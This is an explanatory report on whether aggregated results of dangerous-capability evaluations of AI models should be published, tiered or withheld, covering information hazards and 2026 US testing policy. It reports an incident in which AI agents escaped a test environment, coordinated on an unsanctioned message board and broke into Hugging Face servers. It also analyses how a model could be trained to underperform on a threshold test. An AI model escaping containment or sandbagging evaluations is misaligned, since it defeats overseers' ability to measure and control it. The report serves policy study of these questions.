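# Restricting access to collected information about dangerous AI capabilities

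## What aggregated capability information is and how access to it can be limited

In June 2026, US officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story. That autumn the unit, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing any of its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

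The assessments are a form of capability information, which is any statement of what an AI system can do, from a single test score to a full report with methods and transcripts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce it when they test a new model before release, and government institutes, universities and private testing firms also produce it. An aggregate puts such information from several models, tasks, dates or sources side by side. Much of the material concerns dual-use abilities, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and attackers exploit them. This is why people disagree about whether to publish the aggregates, withhold them or show them only to some readers.

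### What a dangerous capability evaluation produces

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help someone do serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. It produces several kinds of material, some of which would help a wrongdoer much more than others.

The test questions come first, and may be multiple-choice items about laboratory technique or tasks that the model must carry out on a computer. Each stands in for a step in a real attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a worry about novices who have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In the matching test, the model must troubleshoot a virology experiment, on the reasoning that novices get stuck in the lab.

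Elicitation is the work of getting the model's best performance. A model that does badly on a bare question may do much better with tools, extra training on the subject, or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work in steps. Testers may also use a version without refusal training, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for inability.

The run produces transcripts, which are full records of the model's inputs and outputs. The testers use these to compute scores, ideally with a margin of error and a human result for comparison. Readers also need a rule for interpreting a score. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it.

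A further layer covers the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can get from a model. Testers measure how often these safeguards work and how much effort it takes to get round them. The last layer is an overall judgement, often a single word such as "high".

Outsiders usually see the scores and the overall judgement, but much less of the rest. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked spring 2025 company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. Of 23 criteria, at least one company met 16 in part or in full, and eight in full. No company printed an example question, gave full details of its elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. For example, readers could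 not tell whether Anthropic's private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge called for recall or for planning. Reed and colleagues picked these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report at the time contained less. Reporting habits may have changed since then.

Apart from danger, another reason to keep test questions private is that developers can train on a test once it circulates, deliberately or by accident, which makes its scores much less meaningful. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) want evaluation resources kept secure for this reason in *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists. Keeping questions private in this way is compatible with publishing every result.

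Transcripts are the most sensitive layer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that detailed transcripts might reveal facts about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weak points in safeguards. They describe three levels of disclosure to outside testers whom a company has chosen to work with, not to the public. The highest level includes full transcripts. At the lowest, the tester receives only assurances, such as OpenAI's statement to METR, a non-profit testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

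### From single results to an aggregate

An aggregate usually draws on the upper layers, the scores and safeguard results, because compilers can obtain them. In the invented table below, the scores are for versions of the models with safeguards switched off, and the refusal rates are for the versions on sale.

| Model | Software security score | Biology score | Chemistry score | Harmful requests refused | Price per million words |
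|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | 98% | $20 |
| B | 74% | 70% | 40% | 50% | $2 |
| C | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | $1 |

A reader who sees only Model B's row can't tell whether a biology score of 70% is high, a refusal rate of 50% is normal, or $2 is cheap. Comparing all three rows shows that B nearly matches the strongest model in two areas, at a tenth of the price and with far weaker safeguards.

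The reader can combine the scores and refusal rates to estimate how often each model would correctly answer a harmful biology request. If refusals fall evenly on the questions a model could answer and those it could not, this share is the score multiplied by the share of requests not refused. That gives 1.5% for A (0.75 × 0.02), 35% for B (0.70 × 0.50) and 24% for C (0.30 × 0.80). The strongest model, A, is therefore the least useful to a wrongdoer. In chemistry, B and C both come to 20%, and C costs half as much. With a second table from six months earlier, the reader could also estimate how long a cheap model takes to reach the level of an expensive one.

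All of this is just as useful to B's developer, who learns that its safeguards lag behind a competitor's, and to a company deciding which model to buy. The mosaic argument holds that items harmless one by one can be harmful when combined, and its proponents have cases like Model B in mind. Such cases also worry the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of leading developers, advises against drawing undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. But it favours naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. The two pieces of advice conflict for any model like B that is already on sale.

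DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, is a real example of such an aggregate. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the main results. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale published these overall findings but withheld the test data.

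Aggregates can also mislead, often because companies leave out details, such as how a test was run. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed and colleagues recount that when SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A compilation based on OpenAI's figures would have shown no progress in virology between the two generations of models. Neither its compiler nor its readers could catch the error without knowing which version was used.

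### Information hazards

The terms used to describe the risks in this dispute come from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes a faulty score that leads people to trust an unsafe model, because the score is false, although it also does harm. Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by how the information is conveyed, and five of his types are relevant to capability information.

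A data hazard is specific information that is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest match in an evaluation is a transcript in which the model correctly works out a dangerous procedure or writes code that breaks into a real system. Such a transcript is dangerous regardless of what anyone concludes about the model.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can create risk even without specifics. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to repeat it. If a one-line finding reported that a model had completed an entire network intrusion without human help, a rival group would know that trying to match it was worth the effort.

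With an attention hazard, the facts are already known and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do damage, so an adversary faces a "vast search task", and anyone who singles out the most potent options shortens the search. The invented table does this for Model B. Of the five types, attention hazards fit aggregates best, because an aggregate made from public figures adds arrangement and emphasis but no new data. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression draws attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he describes as rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

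Template hazards come from examples that others can imitate. Bostrom had in mind things like a firm's processes and organisational structure, or a bad role model, so applying the term to AI testing extends it somewhat. One example would be a detailed account of how a testing team split an attack into stages, assigned each stage to a separate copy of a model and checked the results. A reader could copy this arrangement without needing the test scores.

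A signalling hazard arises from what a statement, or the act of making it, reveals about its source. A company that announces its model's alarming hacking score also advertises how strong the model is. Silence can also reveal information. If a government institute that reports on biology every quarter skips a report, observers may guess that it found something.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards but expressly declined to judge how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Showing that a table carries an attention hazard therefore does not show that nobody should publish it.

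### Forms of restriction

"Restricting access" covers a wide range of measures. They run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the strictest.

1. Delay. Everyone gets the information eventually, and defenders get it first. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a government clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous new abilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond before the public hears. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that some details of a model's vulnerabilities could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.
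2. Summary. Readers get the conclusion without the breakdown. The Forum allows for this when a model has crossed a danger threshold: researchers might then publish little beyond the overall risk level.
3. Anonymised models. The results appear under labels such as "Model A". This removes the pointer to a particular product but leaves trends visible. It is fragile when there are only a few candidates, since a reader with access to them can rerun a test and match the scores.
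4. Redaction. The publisher strikes out the hazardous words and leaves the rest. McCaslin and colleagues give a specimen question with the pathogen and most of the sample answer blacked out. A reader can still see what kind of task it was, and that it sat in the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty.
5. Vetted readers. Selected people see the details under conditions such as non-disclosure agreements or accounts that expire. McCaslin and colleagues want an independent body, such as a government AI institute, to receive whatever a company leaves out and to attest to it in the public report.
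6. Classification. Secrecy law now governs who may read the material, and officials decide. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the hacking abilities of advanced models, a phrase that Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, quotes in his objection to the halt at CAISI. The order leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.
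7. Not compiling. The individual results stay where they are, public or otherwise, and nobody puts them side by side.
8. Not testing. No result exists, so none can leak.

These measures are easy to combine. DualChem, for example, pairs open summary results with closed test data. Testers can also keep their methods secret. In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders who do not know what the testers measure would struggle to interpret a score even if they obtained one.

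Not compiling the information is the only measure on the list that targets the aggregate itself. It binds only those who agree to it. Its effect also depends on whether the aggregate would contain generated information, which exists only because someone ran a test, or collected information, which others could gather from the same records.

Bostrom's account of military research suggests a rationale for not testing. A country can strengthen an enemy by developing a weapon whose designs then leak, so a state that is already well ahead may be safer if it slows down. The analogy with AI testing is weak in one respect. Not inventing a weapon keeps it from existing, but a model has the same abilities whether or not anyone tests it, and its developer may release it without knowing about them. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about outside testers, who cannot detect a dangerous ability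 until the public already has it if they get no access before release.

### Access to information and access to models

Limiting who may use a model is different from limiting what people may know about it. On 12 June 2026, the White House issued a directive to ban foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes. Customers could no longer use the two models but kept whatever they had already learned about them.

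By contrast, withdrawing an evaluation of an open-weight model leaves the model itself available, because anyone can download, run, test and alter its trained parameters. CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated one such model, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and NIST lists the evaluation on its website. If NIST withdrew it, anyone who wanted the results would have to run their own tests, which takes money and skill but no one's permission.

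Restricting information is least effective when the model is freely available, because users can regenerate much of what the publisher withheld. When outsiders cannot access the model, most capability information is of little practical use to an attacker. Data-hazard material is an exception, because a transcript that contains a working method stays dangerous even if the model that wrote it is offline.

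Testers may also have access to a model without having access to information about it. Charnock and colleagues grade access to the model from black-box (sending questions and reading answers) through grey-box (some view of the internals, and the ability to train the model further) to white-box (full access to the internals). They separately grade what the company tells the tester about training data, deployment settings, internal results and safeguards. A tester who can question a model freely but doesn't know what instructions the company has given it may mistake a refusal caused by those instructions for a lack of ability.

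### The three positions

Some people argue that aggregated information about dangerous capabilities should be withheld because compiling it does part of an attacker's work. They would limit it to the governments and developers who can act on it. Others argue for publishing it because outsiders cannot check safety claims or prepare defences without seeing the results. A third group favours tiered access, in which the public gets the general findings and only vetted people get the hazardous details.

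## The case for withholding it

US officials have acted on this position more than they have argued for it. Their public case consists of an executive order, a few remarks by spokespeople and a letter refusing to release documents. Commentators who find the policy reasonable have supplied some of the other arguments for it.

The main worry is that adversaries will learn which capabilities exist and where to find them. Suppose government testers discover that one American model can break into the control systems of power stations and that its three closest competitors can't. A foreign intelligence service that read their report would know which company to infiltrate and which of its own systems to protect. To learn this without the report, it would need access to all four models, skilled testers and a lot of time. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity,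 made a similar claim on 30 October 2026, when it refused to release 30 records about the government's testing scheme. It said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Actual test results would presumably be more sensitive than those records, which concern the scheme itself.

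A government that learns what a model can do before its public release can also repair its own networks first, or use the model to attack other networks. A columnist at Semafor considers this the real use of the testing scheme, and adds that a lead in cyber offence and defence is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the order behind the scheme as giving the government an "early look" at certain powerful models.

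A secret test should also measure real ability for longer than a public one, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

Finally, a government can publish next year what it withholds today, but it cannot undo a release. As an invented example, suppose a report is worth 10 units to the public now and 7 in six months, and has a 5% chance of helping an attacker do 100 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 5 on average (10 − 0.05 × 100). If officials wait six months and learn by then whether the report is dangerous, they can publish it only if it is harmless, which is worth 6.65 on average (0.95 × 7). Waiting is then better, even though the report is probably harmless. But if officials learn nothing and publish anyway, the average falls to 2 (7 − 0.05 × 100), and if they never publish, it is zero. The argument therefore supports a delay followed by a review,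 but not indefinite withholding.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3 he gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test and a voluntary scheme for companies. He assigned the work to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cyber defence agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

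Section 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the capabilities or set the threshold, leaving both to this process. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the cyber defence agency and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that this places the decision with a security agency instead of a civilian regulator or standards body. The firm expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function, with no public rulemaking.

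The order directs officials to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", without clearly specifying who decides what is appropriate. Its next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally refers to designating a model, but it could also cover sharing the assessments. Either way, the order creates no enforceable rights under section 5, so a developer has no right under it to see how its own model scored.

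Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development would count as a covered frontier model. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government may get access more than 30 days before the general public, because the limit is counted back from the release to partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

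The benchmark covers only hacking, so section 3 contains no reason to keep biology or chemistry results secret. No provision stops a civilian agency from publishing its own assessments, and the instruction to CAISI came separately.

### From May to November 2026

The government began withholding information before the order. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, and the link later led to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters repeated the details of the agreement when it reported the deletion, so the information remained public without the official confirmation.

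By 9 June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in a story that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Two sources later told the newsletter Transformer much the same for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the company took it offline in June, though Transformer found little sign that the results affected the government's decision.

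Accounts differ on how much CAISI has published since. The Journal's sources described a halt to model assessments, while AP wrote more broadly in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The two descriptions are compatible if AP meant the unit's own reports. In July NIST, CAISI's parent body, unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Scale AI also published its overall findings from DualChem. Neither is a CAISI assessment of a particular model, and none of these accounts identifies one issued since the halt. Older work, such as the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, remained available.

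Officials finished the voluntary framework on time. The National Cyber Director's office dates the seven-page text to 31 July, and the White House announced on 3 August that it was complete, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The White House did not publish the text. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the companies nor the government has to release the results of a review or disclose who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". Senators and campaigners asked for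 the framework's release, and the October refusal responded to a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy.

In September the restrictions reportedly extended to an ally. Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays the report. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first letting UK AISI test it, which it had never done before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had received access. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, however. The reported request would allow sharing after US testing, but a UK test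 that begins after release cannot influence the decision to release.

By 8 November, when AP published its story, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told AP that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Publication had not resumed. The Journal's sources had tied the halt to implementing the order, but the order's deadline for building the new testing process had passed more than three months earlier.

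### Stated and inferred reasons

No official quoted in these accounts has named aggregation as the reason for halting CAISI's reports, so citing the halt as an official application of the mosaic argument is speculation. Officials could have made that argument, since CAISI compared models side by side. In his letter objecting to the halt, Senator Budd credited the unit with a leading role in showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

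Officials have said little about most of these decisions, and most of what circulates comes from people the press does not name.

| Decision | Reason given on the record | Reason given anonymously | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the May announcement | None | None clearly stated; the White House was still completing the executive order | Hindustan Times |
| Halting CAISI's reports | None specific; a spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together | Implementation of the order; Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing | Hindustan Times |
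| Keeping the framework confidential | National security, legal protection for shared cybersecurity information, internal deliberation | None | Bot Mutiny |
| Asking companies to delay sharing with UK AISI | None | "They're American companies", and this is the policy for every new frontier model | ITPro |

The reasons for keeping the framework confidential are the best documented, but they have shifted. When Protect Democracy sued in September, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes its spokesperson as adding that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TecnoAndroid describes the benchmark as classified and the framework as unclassified. Yet in October the National Cyber Director's office withheld the framework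 partly under the national security exemption of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to properly classified material. Either someone classified some or all of the text, or the earlier descriptions were imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemption claim in the documents it reviewed.

The press accounts offer three explanations for the halt at CAISI: national security, a contest over who controls testing, and the gap in the unit's leadership. The Journal's story presents national security mainly as background, describing growing alarm about models such as Mythos. No official quoted in the story explains what harm a CAISI report had done or might do.

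The evidence for a contest over control is better, because the documents fit what the unnamed sources said. The order assigns the NSA to designate models and omits CAISI. A national security memo that the White House published the same week mentions security officials in its section on AI threats and also omits CAISI. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Cairncross's office reportedly led much of the order's drafting. All of this is also consistent with a sincere worry about security, because officials who believe test results are dangerous would want a security agency to hold them.

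The leadership gap is the weakest explanation for the halt in publication. The White House removed one director in April, within days of his appointment, but Transformer describes Chris Fall as leading CAISI in June, when he held technical meetings with Anthropic about Mythos. CAISI therefore had a director when it was told to stop publishing. The later vacancy might help explain why nobody has managed to restart publication.

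### What secrecy does against gaming

A danger threshold can tempt a developer to aim for a low score on a leaked test, whereas the usual worry about leaks is inflated scores. If a participating developer's model crosses the threshold, the developer can expect the government to have access to the model for up to 30 days and officials to have a say in who gets it first.

Suppose a model can do 75 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test, and the threshold is 60. A developer with the list of tasks could train the model to fail 16 of those 75, which would lower its score to 59 and leave it just as capable at everything else. If the testers instead drew their 100 tasks in secret from a pool of thousands, the developer could not tell which failures would count. To get a score of about 59, it would have to make the model fail roughly a fifth of all the tasks it can do (16 out of 75), and a model weakened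 that broadly is less dangerous. Secret tasks also make it harder, though not impossible, to train a model to underperform whenever it recognises a test.

The risk of gaming is a good reason to hide the tasks, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold, the kinds of ability that count, or the results. Examination boards commonly publish the syllabus and keep the questions secret, and Scale AI did much the same with DualChem. Supporters of secrecy could reply that adversaries would learn from a published threshold what the US government fears and, by implication, what it thinks it can handle. That may be true, but it is a separate concern from gaming.

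Developers may also be able to work out the threshold through the framework itself. A developer can ask whether a model under development meets the designation, and the answer is yes or no. If the developer can rank versions of its model by hacking ability, it could submit one from the middle of the range, then one from the middle of whichever half still contained the threshold, and so on. Five answers would narrow the threshold to about one thirty-second of the original range. Officials could prevent this by limiting requests, but the order sets no limit, and the framework that might set one is confidential.

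The participating developers are best placed to game the test, and they can see the framework. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, argues that a handful of large companies will know the standards while their competitors guess. If that is right, preventing gaming cannot be the reason for keeping the framework confidential. The classified benchmark is different, because even participants see assessments only "as appropriate". How much of it they have seen is not public.

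### Contesting a secret verdict

A developer that disagrees with a designation has little to base a challenge on. The lawyers at Wilson Sonsini point out that the record is classified and that the order sets neither a standard for the designation nor a deadline for the government's answers. They also consider a designated model a strong candidate for export controls, so the consequences could last well beyond 30 days. Theresa Payton, chief information officer under the Bush administration, told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that nobody has a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

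The NSA might set the threshold too low and catch harmless models, or too high and miss dangerous ones, and outsiders could not tell because nothing would be published in either case. By contrast, outsiders were able to correct OpenAI's virology comparison of o3 and o1, but only because the company had published its figures.

Supporters of secrecy can point out that the scheme is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) disclaims any licence requirement, so a developer that rejects the verdict may release its model anyway. But the administration had already imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, as Transformer recounts. After that, a company may not feel free to ignore the NSA.

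Supporters of withholding have a better answer to the complaint that secrecy leaves the public undefended. In section 2 of the order, Trump told officials to form a clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. He also told them to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital probably needs the patch more than it needs the model's score. But patches don't help a buyer decide which model to trust or a legislator find out whether the testing works.

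Semafor's columnist answers a more basic complaint, that nobody approves drugs by secret methods or crash-tests cars in secret. He replies that the scheme is not that kind of test, because few people expect anyone to certify an AI model as safe. Its value lies in the government's head start. He also thinks the science is so young that the government has little to hide yet. The comparison with cars is weak in a way that helps his side, since hostile states do not study crash-test results for ways to attack. But his point about the young science weakens the case for secrecy. If the methods are immature, outside criticism could improve them a lot, and adversaries have less to learn from them.

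The worry about adversaries also applies unevenly to the reports that CAISI used to publish. A foreign government could learn things from a report on an unreleased American model that it has no other way to learn. China would learn much less from a report on an open-weight Chinese model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, mainly how American testers work and how large they think the gap between American and Chinese models is. Withholding the reports also deprives American companies of a source of warnings, since CAISI's published work included research on significant security vulnerabilities, as Budd's letter noted. An instruction aimed at the danger would have treated these two kinds of report differently, but the one that the Journal's sources described covered model assessments in general.

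Critics told AP that they fear officials could alter or mute the unit's findings in deference to the tech industry. The several agencies that take part in the designation are a limited check on this because they all answer to the same president, though supporters can say that they would notice a distorted result. Reviewers outside the administration who could read the confidential results would be a stronger check. UK AISI was an obvious candidate because it has an agreement with CAISI to share research and model testing, and Transformer found that the companies' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited it with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. If Politico's account is right, the September request means that UK AISI can start work on new American models only after US officials have finished their own tests.

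## The case for publishing it

Supporters of publication argue that people exposed to a danger should be able to see the evidence about it. If someone uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, while the officials who read a confidential assessment of the model may lose nothing. Supporters also argue that publishing results lets outsiders find errors, helps defenders prepare, and helps legislators decide what to regulate. If governments keep their results to themselves, developers become the main public source of information about the safety of their own products.

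In 2026, campaigners for disclosure in Washington mostly asked the government to publish the rules of its testing scheme. The argument for publishing the test results comes mainly from researchers. A government could meet either demand without meeting the other.

### Accountability

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit's lawsuit over the voluntary testing framework, makes the accountability argument most fully. The group argues that secret rules disable the ordinary checks on power. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Companies can't find out why officials left them off the list of "trusted partners", who get early access to powerful models. The public can't tell whether officials chose those partners on merit or as a favour.

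This argument requires only that outsiders would be unable to show that officials had made a bad decision, not that officials have made one. Allen (2026) goes further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's own account of the case. He argues that the public shouldn't assume this administration is acting in good faith, because it has already retaliated against AI companies and used its regulatory power to play firms off against each other.

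Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, agrees that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. But she objects that the order behind it doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She adds that many security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure won't learn the results, although they would have to defend against the models. The government could improve congressional oversight and inform these staff without declassifying the benchmark.

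Some of the people who want the information have decisions to make soon. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points to California legislators voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, investors committing money under rules they can't read, and independent evaluators studying the same weaknesses as the government.

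Legislators also particularly need to compare models. Suppose a state is considering a law on safeguards, and officials know that one model refuses only 50% of harmful requests. They can't tell from that figure alone how widespread the problem is. If four competing models refuse 95%, the problem lies with one company, and enforcement or publicity might fix it. If all five refuse about 50%, the whole industry is at fault and a general rule makes more sense.

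The lawyers' best example of the benefits of publication is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that explained why its safeguards had failed and what it would change, such as restricting internet access and monitoring tests more closely. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluation group, published an analysis that used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 joined the attack. Other developers could then check their own test environments for the same faults.

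The example shows that a detailed account of a serious failure can come out within about six weeks. But METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI invited them, so what the public learned still depended on the company's choice. Supporters of publication would say this is why a government tester should publish too, as CAISI used to do.

### The coalition letter

In September, more than two dozen organisations signed a letter urging the White House to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led it with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and the pro-consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen.

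The groups wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its review process. They warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government and could entrench the largest developers, because they know the rules and open-source companies don't. They also wanted Congress involved. Tim Harper of CDT told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

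According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), allied governments outside the process were also unsure what the framework contained, although some details leaked. Protect Democracy cites Axios reports, based on people briefed on White House meetings, that the framework covers only closed-source models. If so, the voluntary review produces no information about open-weight models, and outsiders would have to learn about those from published tests, such as CAISI's work on DeepSeek. Senator Budd, who objected to losing CAISI's assessments, came closer than the coalition to demanding capability information.

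### The Protect Democracy suit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the government had launched in July. Ten days later, the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

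The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. It chose that deadline mainly because legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September. GOLD EAGLE relied on those protections, and Congress had to decide whether to extend them.

Protect Democracy asked only for what it called the unclassified "procedural and contractual architecture", and expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage. If it got everything it asked for, no test scores would be released, but outsiders would learn how the government decides which models to review and who gets early access. They would need to know this to judge any results that did appear.

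By 15 September the science office had handed over the first 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The AI critic Gary Marcus described the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). He learned little more than that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

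The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement in September. In a status report filed on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the government's index of those records.

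| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects material that another law keeps confidential, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that law. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, presidential communications and legal advice. The government also said it couldn't reasonably separate any part of the records for release.

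The claim about business information is the easiest to understand. The government says the names of trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and a company might well hesitate to share such a list if its competitors could read it. The refusal to release records on legal authority is harder to reconcile with accountability. The only record the government identified on that question is the draft order, so outsiders still don't know which statute, if any, officials rely on. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

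### Results before and after safeguards

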